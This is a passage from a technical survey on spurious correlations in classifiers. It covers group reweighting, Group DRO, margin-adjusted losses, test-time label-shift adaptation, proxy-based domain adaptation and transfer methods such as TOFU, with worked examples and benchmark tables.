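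The table shows worst-group accuracy for the first three data sets. For the other two, where each of ten classes has its own dominant colour or noise pattern, it shows accuracy on test data without that association.

| Data set | ERM | One Gaussian per class | Latent groups | Group DRO with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 85.3% | 89.2% | 88.9% |
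| CivilComments | 66.7% | 75.0% | 78.5% | 73.7% |
| Coloured digits, 0.5% conflicting | 35.2% | 83.2% | 89.0% | 63.1% |
| Coloured digits, 5% conflicting | 82.2% | 96.4% | 98.2% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-10 with noise, 0.5% conflicting | 23.1% | 55.1% | 55.3% | 33.4% |
| CIFAR-10 with noise, 5% conflicting | 39.4% | 74.6% | 78.1% | 57.3% |

Latent groups improved on the single Gaussian by about four points on CelebA and up to seven on the digits, but made no difference on Waterbirds. Group DRO did poorly with ten classes, perhaps because ten labels and ten patterns make 90 conflicting groups, which together hold as little as 0.5% of the data.

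The latent groups also helped against two shortcuts at once. In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object are correlated with the type of car. When both were unusual for the type of car, accuracy fell by 69.2 points for ERM, 16.4 for Group DRO with labels for both shortcuts, and 4.9 for Zhao and Zhang's method. They warn that their method guesses the cluster less reliably when the association is lopsided, as in CelebA.

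With the true groups, Zhao and Zhang's example weights gave 91.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, even though they reverse the association. A classifier that followed such weights should do badly on aligned examples. One likely reason this one didn't is that the example weights had only a weak effect on the network.

### Why weights can stop mattering

Byrd and Lipton tested how much weighting the training examples affects a network that can fit all of them. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with weights from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), the effect had disappeared for most weights. Networks with different weights agreed on the label of a test image 82% of the time, after a majority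 vote over nine runs for each weighting. Runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time.

The exponential loss shows why. If s is the score in favour of the correct label, then

w·e^(−s) = e^(−(s − log w)).

Giving an example a weight of 5 has the same effect as lowering its score by log 5, or 1.6. If the model can classify every example correctly, training keeps raising all the scores to reduce the loss, and a constant 1.6 becomes negligible. Gradient descent on a linear model then converges to the max-margin classifier, which depends on where the examples lie but not on their weights. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) used this fact, and Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analyse the same effect formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

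Example weights can therefore correct statistical skew, which comes from the number of examples in each group, but not geometric skew or memorization. On the four points from earlier, where the max-margin classifier ignores the cluster, balanced example weights keep the classifier's weight on the cluster at zero from the first step. In the example where the hardest aligned cases have a core value of 0.2 and the hardest conflicting ones have a core value of 1, weighted training still ends with the boundary displaced by 0.4.

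Group DRO has the same weakness, since a model with almost no loss on any example has almost no loss in the worst group either. In the 2019 study, with the usual light regularization, Group DRO and ERM both reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the weights still made a difference, with Group DRO reaching 76.9% and ERM 60.0%.

### Keeping the balance effective

Group weights keep their effect if a strong penalty on the parameters stops the model from fitting every example. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty from its usual 0.0001 to 1 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, and Group DRO reached worst-group accuracies of 84.6% and 86.7%. ERM with the same penalties fell to 21.3% and 37.8%, so the penalty helped only in combination with balancing. A stronger penalty did not help their text model on MultiNLI. Byrd and Lipton object that the effect of the weights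 then depends on the strength of the penalty, and that engineers have no way to know which strength produces the intended weighting. They also found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect.

Early stopping works if training ends while the conflicting examples still have a substantial loss. With early stopping, Group DRO reached 86.0% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI. The Waterbirds network classified only 80% of its training images correctly when training stopped. Choosing when to stop usually requires validation examples with known groups, because average accuracy may still be rising. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes theoretical results for this case, in which the weights' benefit depends on how they affect the margin and how well they match the source to the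 target.

Subsampling still works when a model fits every training example, because removing examples changes the max-margin classifier. The smallest group must still have enough examples for the model to learn the core feature. In the 2020 study, Sagawa and colleagues kept 3.4% of the CelebA training set. A large network trained on these images misclassified 15.1% of its worst group, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the images with group weights. Both had an average error of about 11%. With subsampling, larger networks did better on the worst group than smaller ones.

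Another solution is to change the margins themselves. *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* analyses a loss of the form

log(1 + e^(−Δ_g·s + ι_g)),

where Δ_g and ι_g are constants for each group. The additive constant ι_g acts like a weight and eventually stops mattering. The factor Δ_g does not, because training now approaches the smallest parameters for which every example has a score of at least 1/Δ_g. A smaller Δ_g for the conflicting group therefore gives it a larger margin. In the geometric example above, requiring a score of 5 instead of 1 from conflicting examples changes the core weight from 1.67 to 5 and the cluster weight from 0.67 to 0, which removes the displacement entirely.

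The paper proves that this loss can bring the worst-group error close to zero as the number of features grows, even if conflicting examples are very rare. The main conditions are that

- the features are normally distributed around their group means, and the core features are at least as informative as the cluster features,
- the number of features exceeds a constant times n² log n, where n is the number of training examples,
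- the strength of the features grows faster than the square root of their number,
- Δ_g is roughly proportional to the group's share of the training data.

With weights and additive constants alone, the worst-group error can stay above a fixed level in the same setting. The condition on the number of features is strict, since 1,000 examples would require millions of features, but the paper suggests that this is a limitation of the proof. The rule that sets Δ_g by group size is only a guide. If conflicting examples make up 10% of the data in the geometric example, the rule requires them to have nine times the score, which moves the boundary slightly too far the other way.

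### The cost if the association persists

Balancing discards information that is useful while the association lasts. The table uses the two-feature model with μ = σ = 1, clearly visible clusters and a source ρ of 0.9. Each row gives the weights for a different assumed target and the errors of a classifier that follows them exactly.

| Assumed target ρ | Weight, aligned | Weight, conflicting | Effective sample | Error if ρ stays at 0.9 | Error if ρ falls to 0.5 |
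|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (no re-weighting) | 1 | 1 | 100% | 7.0% | 27.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 2 | 90% | 7.9% | 21.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 3 | 69% | 9.8% | 18.0% |
| 0.5 (balanced) | 0.56 | 5 | 36% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Weighting the examples for a ρ of 0.7 adds less than three percentage points to the error if the association persists, and gives most of the protection of full balancing if it disappears. An engineer who is unsure about the target may therefore prefer partial balancing, which also leaves a larger effective sample.

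The benchmarks show the same pattern. When Kirichenko and colleagues weighted the test groups by their training proportions, DFR lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%, tripling the error rate. Average accuracy fell by four points on CelebA, but by less than one on MultiNLI. Better training would not remove all of this loss in accuracy, which is consistent with the trade-off that Bombari and Mondelli prove for linear regression.

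### The cost of wrong cluster labels

If some examples are assigned to the wrong cluster, balancing removes only part of the dependence. Based on the earlier calculation for mixed clusters, the damage could be large.

Zhao and Zhang measured the effect by giving three methods their inferred groups instead of the true ones. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, true groups | Waterbirds, inferred groups | CelebA, true groups | CelebA, inferred groups |
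|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.5% | 88.9% | 85.2% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 91.5% | 88.3% | 85.9% |
| Balancing with latent groups | 91.8% | 90.6% | 89.1% | 89.2% |

The losses are at most four points, even though the inferred groups were far from accurate. At the setting Zhao and Zhang recommend, the F1 score for the smallest group was 0.64 on Waterbirds and 0.47 on CelebA. The Group DRO and DFR figures for true groups match those in the original papers, so differences in training may account for part of the gap. The errors in the inferred groups are also not random. As with the neural classification tree, the misplaced aligned images are ones the biased network misclassified, so extra weight on them probably does less damage. If annotators mislabeled backgrounds at random, typical aligned images would end up in the conflicting groups, and the loss could be closer to the one calculated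 earlier.

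## Adapting to new cluster proportions with unlabelled data

Balancing the groups discards any information the cluster gives about the label in new data. An engineer with unlabelled inputs from the target, such as photographs from a new reserve, can instead estimate how cluster and label are related there and move the boundary accordingly. In the Gaussian model, when ρ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, this correction lowers the source classifier's error from 49% to 7%, compared with 16% for the rule that ignores the cluster.

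### Treating label and cluster as one label

*Beyond Invariance* proposes a method of this kind, Test-Time Label-Shift Adaptation. It applies older corrections for label shift to the pair (y,c), so the bird data have four "labels", one for each group. It has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the source data to predict the group, which gives p_source(y,c|x). This requires cluster labels for the training examples.
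2. Count the groups in the source data to obtain p_source(y,c).
3. Estimate p_target(y,c) from the unlabelled target inputs.
4. For each target input, compute

p_target(y,c|x) ∝ [p_source(y,c|x) / p_source(y,c)] · p_target(y,c),

and add up the clusters to get the probability of each label.

By Bayes' rule, the fraction in brackets equals p(x|y,c) up to a factor that is the same for every group. If p(x|y,c) is the same in the target data, multiplying the fraction by the target's group shares gives the right answer. The engineer doesn't need a model of the images and can adapt the same classifier to many targets without retraining it.

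In the first step, training adds log p_source(y,c) to each group's score before computing the loss, a technique called logit adjustment. The scores without this term then describe a population in which all groups are equally common, which makes the network less likely to learn the shortcut. After training, a calibration step divides the scores by a constant T and adds a constant to each group's score. These constants are fitted on held-out source examples so that, for instance, about 70% of the images given a 70% probability of belonging to a group do belong to it.

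### Estimating the new proportions

The third step uses expectation–maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating each target image's group and recounting the groups. If π(y,c) is the current estimate of the target shares, one round is

- E step: r_n(y,c) ∝ [p_source(y,c|x_n) / p_source(y,c)] · π(y,c) for each image n,
- M step: the new π(y,c) is the average of r_n(y,c) over all images.

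EM starts its estimate at the source shares. For example, suppose 80% of waterbirds and 20% of landbirds have long necks, on either background. Waterbirds make up 90% of the birds over water in the source but only 10% in the target, and the engineer doesn't know the target share. Of 100 unlabelled target pictures with water, 26 show a long neck. Because the background is visible, EM can treat the water pictures separately.

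The source classifier gives a long-necked bird over water a 97.3% probability of being a waterbird, and a short-necked one 69.2%. In the first round, the E step leaves these probabilities unchanged because π equals the source shares. The M step averages them:

0.26 × 97.3% + 0.74 × 69.2% = 76.5%.

The estimated share of waterbirds over water therefore drops from 90% to 76.5%. With this new share, the two probabilities become 92.9% and 44.9%, and the second round lowers the estimate to 57.4%. The estimate falls to 13% after ten rounds and continues towards 10%.

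EM can estimate the share of waterbirds, s, from how common long necks are. The share of long necks is 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s), which equals 26% only when s is 10%. If long necks were equally common in both kinds of bird, every s would fit the pictures equally well. When the inputs distinguish the groups, the likelihood that EM maximizes has a single peak, so its starting point doesn't matter.

After the correction, even a long-necked bird over water has a 31% probability of being a waterbird, so the adapted classifier calls every bird over water a landbird and misclassifies 10% of them. Classifying by neck length alone would misclassify 20%, and the source classifier, which calls them all waterbirds, misclassifies 90%.

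### Results on digits, X-rays and the usual benchmarks

*Beyond Invariance* tested the method on a version of Colored MNIST, training at a ρ of 0.95 and testing on 21 targets with ρ between 1 and 0. ERM's AUROC fell steadily as the target moved away from the source. Two classifiers designed to ignore colour, one trained on subsampled groups and one with logit adjustment alone, each performed about equally well on every target. The adapted classifier's results formed a U, matching the better of these two at a ρ of 0.5, where colour does not predict the label, and beating both elsewhere.

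The adapted classifier received 64 or 512 unlabelled images at a time, and the larger batches brought it closer to a classifier given the true proportions. In the neck example, if half the images show water, the estimated share of waterbirds over water has a standard error of 13 percentage points with a batch of 64 and less than 5 with a batch of 512.

The second test used CheXpert, with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) as the label and the patient's sex as the cluster. Logistic regression on features from a pretrained X-ray network identified sex with an AUROC of 0.973 and effusion with only 0.861. The paper's explanation is that breasts are often visible in frontal X-rays. The results followed the same pattern as on the digits. However, the researchers set ρ by choosing how many images to take from each group of one collection, which kept p(x|y,c) fixed by design. It could change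 if the classifier were moved to another hospital.

Results on the standard benchmarks are more mixed. Each cell below shows average test accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, with settings chosen for average accuracy.

| Data set | ERM | Subsampling | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 93.2% / 80.6% | 93.5% / 82.9% | 95.2% / 87.7% |
| CelebA | 95.9% / 40.3% | 93.4% / 67.6% | 95.6% / 47.4% |
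| MultiNLI | 82.7% / 67.4% | 72.2% / 66.4% | 82.6% / 56.6% |
| CivilComments | 88.0% / 52.2% | 79.6% / 76.1% | 85.0% / 70.1% |

Adaptation clearly improved on ERM's average only on Waterbirds, where the group shares change most. The shares hardly change on CelebA and MultiNLI, so there was little to correct. On CivilComments, adaptation did three points worse than ERM. The paper suggests this is because ERM had learned features suited to the largest group, which is even more common in the target.

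Adaptation can also reduce accuracy on a small group, as its worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI shows. It optimizes average accuracy on the target, where a rare group has little weight. When the goal is worst-group accuracy, the paper uses the logit-adjusted classifier without the EM step. With settings chosen for that goal, this classifier's worst-group accuracy was between 76% and 88% on all four data sets.

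### Using clusters recorded in the target

A hospital usually knows the age of every patient, including those without a diagnosis. Cheng and colleagues make use of such records. They split the input into group features x₁, such as age or background, and the remaining features x₂. They observe both in the source and in the target, while the labels are available only in the source. They then model the change in proportions as an exponential tilt,

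p_target(x₁,y) / p_source(x₁,y) = exp(α_y + β_y·x₁),

where α_y and β_y are constants to estimate for each label. The best log-odds of label 1 change by

α₁ − α₀ + (β₁ − β₀)·x₁.

If x₁ takes only two values, such as land and water, the tilt can represent any change in the group shares. For a numerical feature such as age, it assumes each additional year changes the log-odds by the same amount, so it would misrepresent a disease that had become more common among both children and the elderly.

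In their simulation, the odds of label 1 fall from 4 to 0.2 when x₁ is 0, and rise from 0.25 to 3 when x₁ is 1. The log-odds therefore have to change by −3.0 in the first case and +2.5 in the second. Unlabelled data can determine these changes under two conditions:

- Both labels are possible for every input in the source.
- The remaining features still affect the probability of the label at enough different values of x₁. For a single two-valued feature, this means at both values.

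In the earlier example, the necks satisfied the second condition. If the rest of the picture gave no information about the type of bird over water, a change in the share of waterbirds there would be undetectable from the unlabelled pictures.

The estimator has two steps. The first fits a logistic regression g(x) for the probability of label 1 in the source. For any values of the constants, the tilt then implies how much more common an input is in the target than in the source:

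w(x) = exp(α₀ + β₀·x₁)·(1 − g(x)) + exp(α₁ + β₁·x₁)·g(x).

The second step chooses the constants for which w(x) best predicts whether an input came from the source or the target.

In the simulation, with 500 examples from each distribution, the corrected classifier was 84.2% accurate, compared with 53.5% for the uncorrected one and 85.3% for one trained on target labels. On Waterbirds, using features from a pretrained network, the three classifiers scored 90.7%, 73.8% and 93.6%, respectively. Always answering "landbird" would have scored 78%, more than the uncorrected classifier. Retraining on source examples weighted by the estimated tilt gave 89.4%. The corrected classifier still missed 29% of the waterbirds.

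An engineer can also use the estimated tilt to anticipate poor performance before any target labels arrive. When Cheng and colleagues ignored the shift, they estimated an AUROC of 0.932 for the uncorrected classifier on Waterbirds, but its actual AUROC was 0.786. Using their method, they estimated 0.897 for the corrected classifier, whose actual AUROC was 0.930.

### When the source lacks a whole group

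The first of those conditions fails if a group is empty. For example, if the source contains no waterbirds over water, every labelled picture with water shows a landbird. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (Ying, Jin and colleagues, 2025) shows that unlabelled target pictures can partly compensate for the missing group if their backgrounds are known.

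Over land, both labels occur in the source and the usual correction applies. Over water, the target pictures are a mixture of landbirds, which the source also contains, and waterbirds, which it lacks. If h is the share of landbirds in this mixture, then

p_target(waterbird | x, water) = 1 − h · p(x | landbird, water) / p_target(x | water).

A classifier trained to distinguish source pictures with water from target pictures with water provides the ratio on the right. Suppose h is 60%. If a kind of picture is one tenth as common among the source's landbirds over water as among the target's water pictures, it has a 94% probability of showing a waterbird. If it is 1.5 times as common, the probability is 10%.

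Estimating h is the difficult part. The target's water pictures might contain many waterbirds, some of which look just like landbirds, or fewer waterbirds that all look distinctive. To tell these cases apart, the method needs an "anchor set", a region of inputs where landbirds occur but waterbirds never do. All target pictures in that region must show landbirds, so counting them gives h. Without such a region, h has to come from another source, and the formal identification result of Ying and colleagues assumes that the missing group's share of the target is known.

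On Waterbirds, with all waterbirds over water removed from the source, the method was in most settings more accurate than both the uncorrected source classifier and a correction for label frequencies alone. It did best when the source contained many landbirds over water, the only labelled pictures with that background. When waterbirds or landbirds over land were very rare in the source or the target, it could be less accurate than both alternatives. The method doesn't cover the harder version of Waterbirds, which lacks two groups, or a target with a new background such as sky.

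### Subgroups that nobody recorded

The methods so far require someone to know the clusters in the source. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues start with the easier case, in which the source records the subgroup c and only its share p(c) changes. They adjust the prediction with

p_target(y|x) ∝ Σ_c p_source(y|x,c) · p_source(c|x) · p_target(c)/p_source(c).

In the earlier clinic, the share of older patients rises from 50% to 80%. The probability that a patient with the symptom is older then rises from 54% to 82%, which raises the patient's probability of disease from 46% to 53%.

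To estimate p_target(c), the engineer can count how many of the new patients have the symptom. It occurs in 42% of older patients and 36% of younger ones, so its overall frequency rises from 39% to 40.8%. Unlimited data would give the new age mix exactly, but with 1,000 patients the measured frequency has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The estimated share of older patients therefore has a standard error of about 26 points. A more informative set of symptoms would reduce this error.

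If nobody recorded the subgroup even in the source, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues require two additional variables there:

- A concept is an intermediate description through which the input relates to the label within each subgroup. One example is a physician's summary of how far an infection has spread.
- A proxy is a noisy sign of the subgroup that is independent of everything else once the subgroup is known. A patient's region, for instance, may indicate income.

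For patients with the same concept, the method tabulates how often each input value occurs with each proxy value, once for all patients and once for ill patients only. Both tables mix the same subgroups, but the second weights each subgroup by its disease rate. An eigendecomposition that compares the two tables recovers those rates and the distribution of the proxy in each subgroup. It doesn't identify which subgroup is which, but the adjustment formula doesn't need that because it sums over the subgroups. There must be finitely many subgroups with different disease rates, and the input and the proxy must each have at least as many values as there are subgroups.

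In a simulation, one of two subgroups made up 10% of the source data and 90% of the target data. ERM's AUROC on the target was 0.686. A neural version of the method, structured to match the assumed relations between the variables, reached 0.813. When the subgroups in the source were known, AUROC was 0.917, almost the same as with training on target labels. A similar network without the assumed structure did no better than ERM. With a very noisy proxy, the version based on eigendecomposition of continuous data did worse than ERM. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues add that the assumptions are usually untestable because nobody observes the subgroup.

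In *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024) look for a "bridge function" instead of reconstructing the subgroups. This function assigns a number to each combination of proxy and concept values so that the average of these numbers gives the correct prediction for any mix of subgroups.

Leaving symptoms and concepts aside, suppose that 80% of the clinic's older patients and 20% of its younger ones have a long-term prescription. The disease rates are still 40% and 20%. The bridge function is 0.467 for patients with a prescription and 0.133 for those without, because

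0.8 × 0.467 + 0.2 × 0.133 = 0.40 and 0.2 × 0.467 + 0.8 × 0.133 = 0.20.

If 80% of the target's patients are older, 68% of all its patients have a prescription, and the bridge function averages 0.36, which is the correct disease rate. The function's values for patients with and without a prescription are not the disease rates of those two groups, which would change with the age mix.

The bridge function also works for subgroups that vary continuously, such as income, but it requires the proxy and the concept in the target data too. Tsai and colleagues offer an alternative that uses labelled data from several sources with different mixes of subgroups instead of concepts. It needs at least as many sources as there are subgroups. They show by example that no finite number of sources is enough in general when the subgroup is continuous, although two sources still helped in their experiments.

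The table summarizes what each method has to observe.

| Method | In the source | In the target |
|---|---|---|
| Test-Time Label-Shift Adaptation | Input, label, cluster | Input |
| Group-label shift | Input, label, cluster | Input, cluster |
| One missing group | Input, label, cluster, for three of four groups | Input, cluster |
| Latent subgroup, reconstructed | Input, label, concept, proxy | Input |
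| Latent subgroup, bridge function | Input, label, concept, proxy | Input, concept, proxy |
| Latent subgroup, several sources | Input, label, proxy, from each source | Input, proxy |

### Adapting or ignoring the cluster

A classifier that ignores the cluster can be deployed without target data, and it keeps working if the proportions change again. An adapted classifier depends on the target data staying representative. In the Gaussian model, a boundary adapted to ρ = 0.1 beats the rule that ignores the cluster only while ρ stays below about 0.27. If ρ returns to 0.9, the adapted boundary misclassifies 49% of examples. Repeating the EM step on each new batch reduces this risk, but small batches give noisy estimates.

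Poor calibration can distort the estimate even with plenty of data. Suppose the source classifier in the neck example is overconfident and doubles all its log-odds. It then gives short-necked birds over water an 84% probability of being waterbirds instead of 69%. Its accuracy on the source doesn't reveal the problem, because its predicted labels stay the same. On the same target pictures, however, EM now estimates a waterbird share of 59% instead of 10%. The resulting classifier uses the neck alone and misclassifies 20% of the birds over water, which is no better than ignoring the background. Calibration with T = 2 would fully correct this. When *Beyond Invariance* omitted calibration on CheXpert, a large gap opened between the adapted classifier and the one given the true proportions.

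A change in p(x|y,c) is harder to detect. Suppose waterbirds make up half of the target's birds over water, but a new camera angle hides some necks. Long necks are now visible in 50% of waterbirds and 10% of landbirds, so they appear in 30% of the pictures. Because EM assumes that p(x|y,c) is unchanged, it fits the drop in long necks by lowering the estimated share of waterbirds to 17%. The adapted classifier then calls every bird over water a landbird and is wrong half the time, while a classifier that used the neck alone would be wrong 30% of the time. *Beyond Invariance* identifies the assumption that p(x|y,c) stays fixed as the method's central weakness. Recording more attributes as part of the cluster makes the assumption more plausible, but also increases the number of groups to estimate.

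Ignoring the cluster requires the input to contain features that reflect the label and are unaffected by the cluster. *Beyond Invariance* calls such a case "purely spurious". A bird pasted onto a background comes close to it. The negated reviews discussed earlier do not, but adaptation can still correct their base rate. In other cases, the law or a hospital's policy may forbid using the cluster. The adapted X-ray classifier uses the patient's sex to diagnose effusion, and higher accuracy may not justify that.

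Adaptation also does not determine which attribute is the cluster. In the pooled digits from the impossibility argument, shape matches the label in 75% of examples and colour in 85%. If shape and colour point to the same label in only 30% of the unlabelled target images, colour's match with the label may have fallen to 10% while shape's stayed the same, or shape's may have fallen to 21% while colour's stayed the same. In the first case, treating colour as the cluster produces a classifier that predicts the opposite of the label colour suggests and is right 90% of the time, while treating shape as the cluster produces one that follows colour and is right 10% of the time.

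## Carrying cluster knowledge over from related tasks

An engineer who cannot identify a shortcut in one data set may already have seen it in another. For example, an engineer whose only data on sheep and antelopes is a set of labelled photographs may earlier have built a classifier for camels and cows from several collections in which the backgrounds varied. In this section, the source is the earlier task or data set and the target is the new one. The engineer could reuse the source's feature extractor, its description of the clusters, or its labels.

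### Why a robust feature extractor need not protect the next task

Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features*, first tried to reuse the feature extractor. Their source task was to tell the digit 0 from 1 in Colored MNIST. It had two training environments in which colour predicted the label to different degrees, which let them train a classifier that ignored colour. The target task was to tell 2 from 3, with a single training environment and a test set in which the association between colour and label was reversed. They trained a new classifier on the source features, either keeping the features fixed or fine-tuning them. Both versions scored at most 41% on the test set, worse than guessing.

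A classifier can ignore colour even though its features still contain it. Suppose the last layer receives two features, h₁ = u + v and h₂ = u − v, where u describes the shape and v the colour. The score h₁ + h₂ = 2u doesn't depend on colour. But a new task needs a new last layer, which can just as easily compute h₁ − h₂ = 2v. If colour predicts the new label better than shape does in training, ERM will favour colour. Fine-tuning doesn't prevent this, because the new task's loss doesn't penalise the use of colour.

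Reused features can also be useless for the new task. In reviews that rate a beer's look, aroma and palate separately, the words that praise its look are little help in judging its aroma. Bao and colleagues suggest that edges and other simple image patterns transfer more easily, which would explain why fixed features worked much better on bird images than on beer reviews.

### Transferring the unstable features

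Their own method, TOFU (for "transfer of unstable features"), carries over a description of the shortcut. It has five steps:

1. Train a separate classifier fᵢ in each source environment Eᵢ.
2. Apply fᵢ to every other source environment Eⱼ, and separate the examples it gets right from those it gets wrong. If camels stand on sand more reliably in Eᵢ than in Eⱼ, the camels that fᵢ misses in Eⱼ are mostly those on grass.
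3. Train a network f_Z to place examples with the same label close together if fᵢ got both right, and far apart if it got only one right.
4. Compute f_Z for the target examples, and use k-means to split the examples of each label into two clusters.
5. Train the target classifier to minimize the loss in its worst cluster, as Group DRO does.

Step 3 works on batches. If A and B are two batches that fᵢ classified correctly, W is a batch it got wrong, and f̄ is the average of f_Z over a batch, the loss is

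max(0, δ + ‖f̄(A) − f̄(B)‖² − ‖f̄(A) − f̄(W)‖²),

with δ = 0.3. All three batches have the same label. When Bao and colleagues dropped this restriction, accuracy fell from 69% to 19% in one digit experiment and from 67% to 19% in another, because the features then mixed the colour with information specific to the source labels.

### What the theorem guarantees

A theorem supports the use of errors in step 2. Let Z be the unstable feature and Z̄ its average over a batch. Bao and colleagues prove that, for large enough batches,

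‖Z̄(A) − Z̄(B)‖ < ‖Z̄(A) − Z̄(W)‖.

They assume two labels and the following conditions:

- Z is independent of the core features within each label.
- Both labels are equally common in each environment, and the overall frequency of each value of Z doesn't change between environments.
- fᵢ has learned the true probability of the label in Eᵢ, given the core features and Z. The proof treats it as choosing its answers at random with these probabilities.
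- Labels and values of Z are evenly distributed among the correct predictions, and also among the wrong ones.
- Z has a positive covariance with the label in both environments, and a larger one in Eᵢ.

Suppose that shape matches the label in 75% of images everywhere, while colour matches it in 90% of Eᵢ and 80% of Eⱼ. A direct calculation under these assumptions shows how the predictions of fᵢ on Eⱼ separate the two features:

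| Colour matches the label in Eᵢ | Colour matches, correct predictions | Colour matches, wrong predictions | Shape matches, correct predictions | Shape matches, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 31% | 80% | 58% |
| 80%, as in Eⱼ | 91% | 50% | 84% | 50% |

The second row shows that the environments have to differ, because otherwise errors separate the images by shape almost as strongly as by colour. The theorem doesn't rule out a gap in the core feature, and in the first row shape still differs between correct and wrong predictions. f_Z may therefore encode some shape information, which matters if the target task depends on the same core feature.

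### Results over 12 transfers

Bao and colleagues tested TOFU on 12 pairs of tasks from four data sets. The digit tasks each had five classes and five colours. For the beer reviews, they added an artificial word that usually matched the label. The medical abstracts concerned gene mutations linked to cancer, and the shortcut was whether an abstract mentioned breast cancer. The bird tasks were to tell seabirds or waterfowl from landbirds, with the background as the shortcut. In the test data, the association between shortcut and label was reversed for digits and beer reviews and absent for abstracts and birds.

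Each row below gives the test accuracy averaged over the transfers within one data set. "Joint training" means fitting both tasks with shared features. The last column gives the accuracy when the true value of the unstable feature defines the groups.

| Data set (transfers) | ERM | Fixed source features | Fine-tuned features | Joint training | TOFU | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (2) | 11.0% | 16.8% | 11.4% | 10.9% | 68.0% | 68.3% |
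| Beer reviews (6) | 55.4% | 28.7% | 55.8% | 56.8% | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| Medical abstracts (2) | 75.5% | 67.9% | 75.7% | 66.5% | 80.7% | 81.6% |
| Birds (2) | 78.5% | 91.2% | 80.1% | 90.8% | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| All 12 | 55.2% | 43.7% | 55.8% | 56.4% | 79.3% | 79.6% |

TOFU averaged 22.9 points more than joint training, the best of the other methods, and came within 0.3 points of training with the true groups. Most of this lead comes from the digits and beers, where the researchers had added the spurious correlation themselves and then reversed it. On the abstracts and birds, TOFU led the best alternative by about five points.

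Tuning probably also explains part of TOFU's lead. The validation data had the same association as the training data, and the other methods chose their settings by average accuracy on the validation data. TOFU clustered the validation examples and chose its settings by performance on the worst cluster. Bao and colleagues credit this choice for TOFU's surprising result on aroma reviews, where it reached about 75%, compared with 68% for a classifier trained on two aroma environments and tuned on average accuracy.

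A test on CelebA was closer to ordinary practice because its environments were not built around the shortcut. The source task was to detect eyeglasses, with younger and older people as the two environments. The target task was to detect blond hair, using training images of older people only. Bao and colleagues averaged worst-group accuracy over 38 other attributes. TOFU reached 84.9%, compared with 66.8% for the best alternative and 61.0% for ERM. GEORGE and EIIL, which infer groups from the target data alone, reached 63.3% and 57.6%.

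On CelebA, however, the share of men differed by only 14 percentage points between TOFU's clusters, compared with 2 points for EIIL. The large gain in accuracy is therefore hard to attribute to a clean separation by gender.

### When the clusters themselves transfer

TOFU needs source labels and environments. In *Transfer Learning in High-Dimensional Clustering*, Chakraborty and Nandy (2026) study the narrower question of when one unlabeled data set helps to find the clusters in another. They only recover clusters, and do not study spurious labels or classifiers that might use the clusters as a shortcut.

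In their basic model, each target example is

X = z·θ_T + noise,

where z is +1 or −1 depending on the cluster, θ_T is a list of d numbers, and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ_T in every feature. The source follows the same model with its own θ_S and σ_S. Three quantities determine whether transfer works:

- The target's signal strength, Δ_T = ‖θ_T‖/σ_T.
- The source's signal strength, Δ_S = ‖θ_S‖/σ_S.
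- The alignment μ, the absolute cosine of the angle between θ_T and θ_S. It is 1 if the clusters separate along the same line and 0 if the two lines are perpendicular.

With n_T target examples, clustering the target alone succeeds if

Δ_T ≫ max{1, (d/n_T)^¼},

where "≫" means that the ratio of the two sides grows without limit as the data grow. If the target signal is too weak for this, n_S source examples can make up for it, up to logarithmic factors, when

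- Δ_S ≫ (d/n_S)^¼, so that an algorithm can find the direction of the source clusters,
- μ·Δ_T ≫ 1, so that the target clusters remain apart along that direction,
- μ·Δ_S·Δ_T ≫ √(d/n_S), which covers the error in the estimated direction.

The algorithm estimates the source direction, projects each target example onto it and assigns the example's cluster by the sign of the projection. Chakraborty and Nandy also prove that no method can succeed unless the data reach fixed multiples of either the target-only threshold or these three thresholds.

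For example, 16 target examples with 10,000 features give a target-only threshold of about (10,000/16)^¼ = 5, so a signal strength of 3 is probably too weak. If the source is large enough to give its direction exactly, projection puts a share Φ(−μ·Δ_T) of the target examples in the wrong cluster, which is 0.3% at an alignment of 0.9, 7% at 0.5 and 27% at 0.2. More source data cannot reduce these errors, because they come from the angle between the source and target directions.

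A poorly aligned source can make clustering worse. Chakraborty and Nandy separated two kinds of immune cell in one patient's lung tissue, using three other patients as possible sources. One source improved the clustering substantially, another helped less, and the third could make it worse than clustering the target alone. They therefore propose a rule that clusters the target first and uses the source only if the clusters are too close together to stand out from the noise.

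An engineer could use this approach to find backgrounds within each label. The method doesn't determine which cluster is which, but that doesn't matter if all clusters get equal weight. Good alignment is not evidence that a cluster is spurious, because two collections of bird photographs may also share the direction that separates long necks from short ones.

### When borrowed labels help or mislead

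The remaining option is to add labelled source examples to the target's training set. This is safe under covariate shift, the case described in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026), where source labels remain valid and importance weights only have to correct how often each kind of input occurs. A spurious dependence between cluster and label is not covariate shift when the features reveal the cluster.

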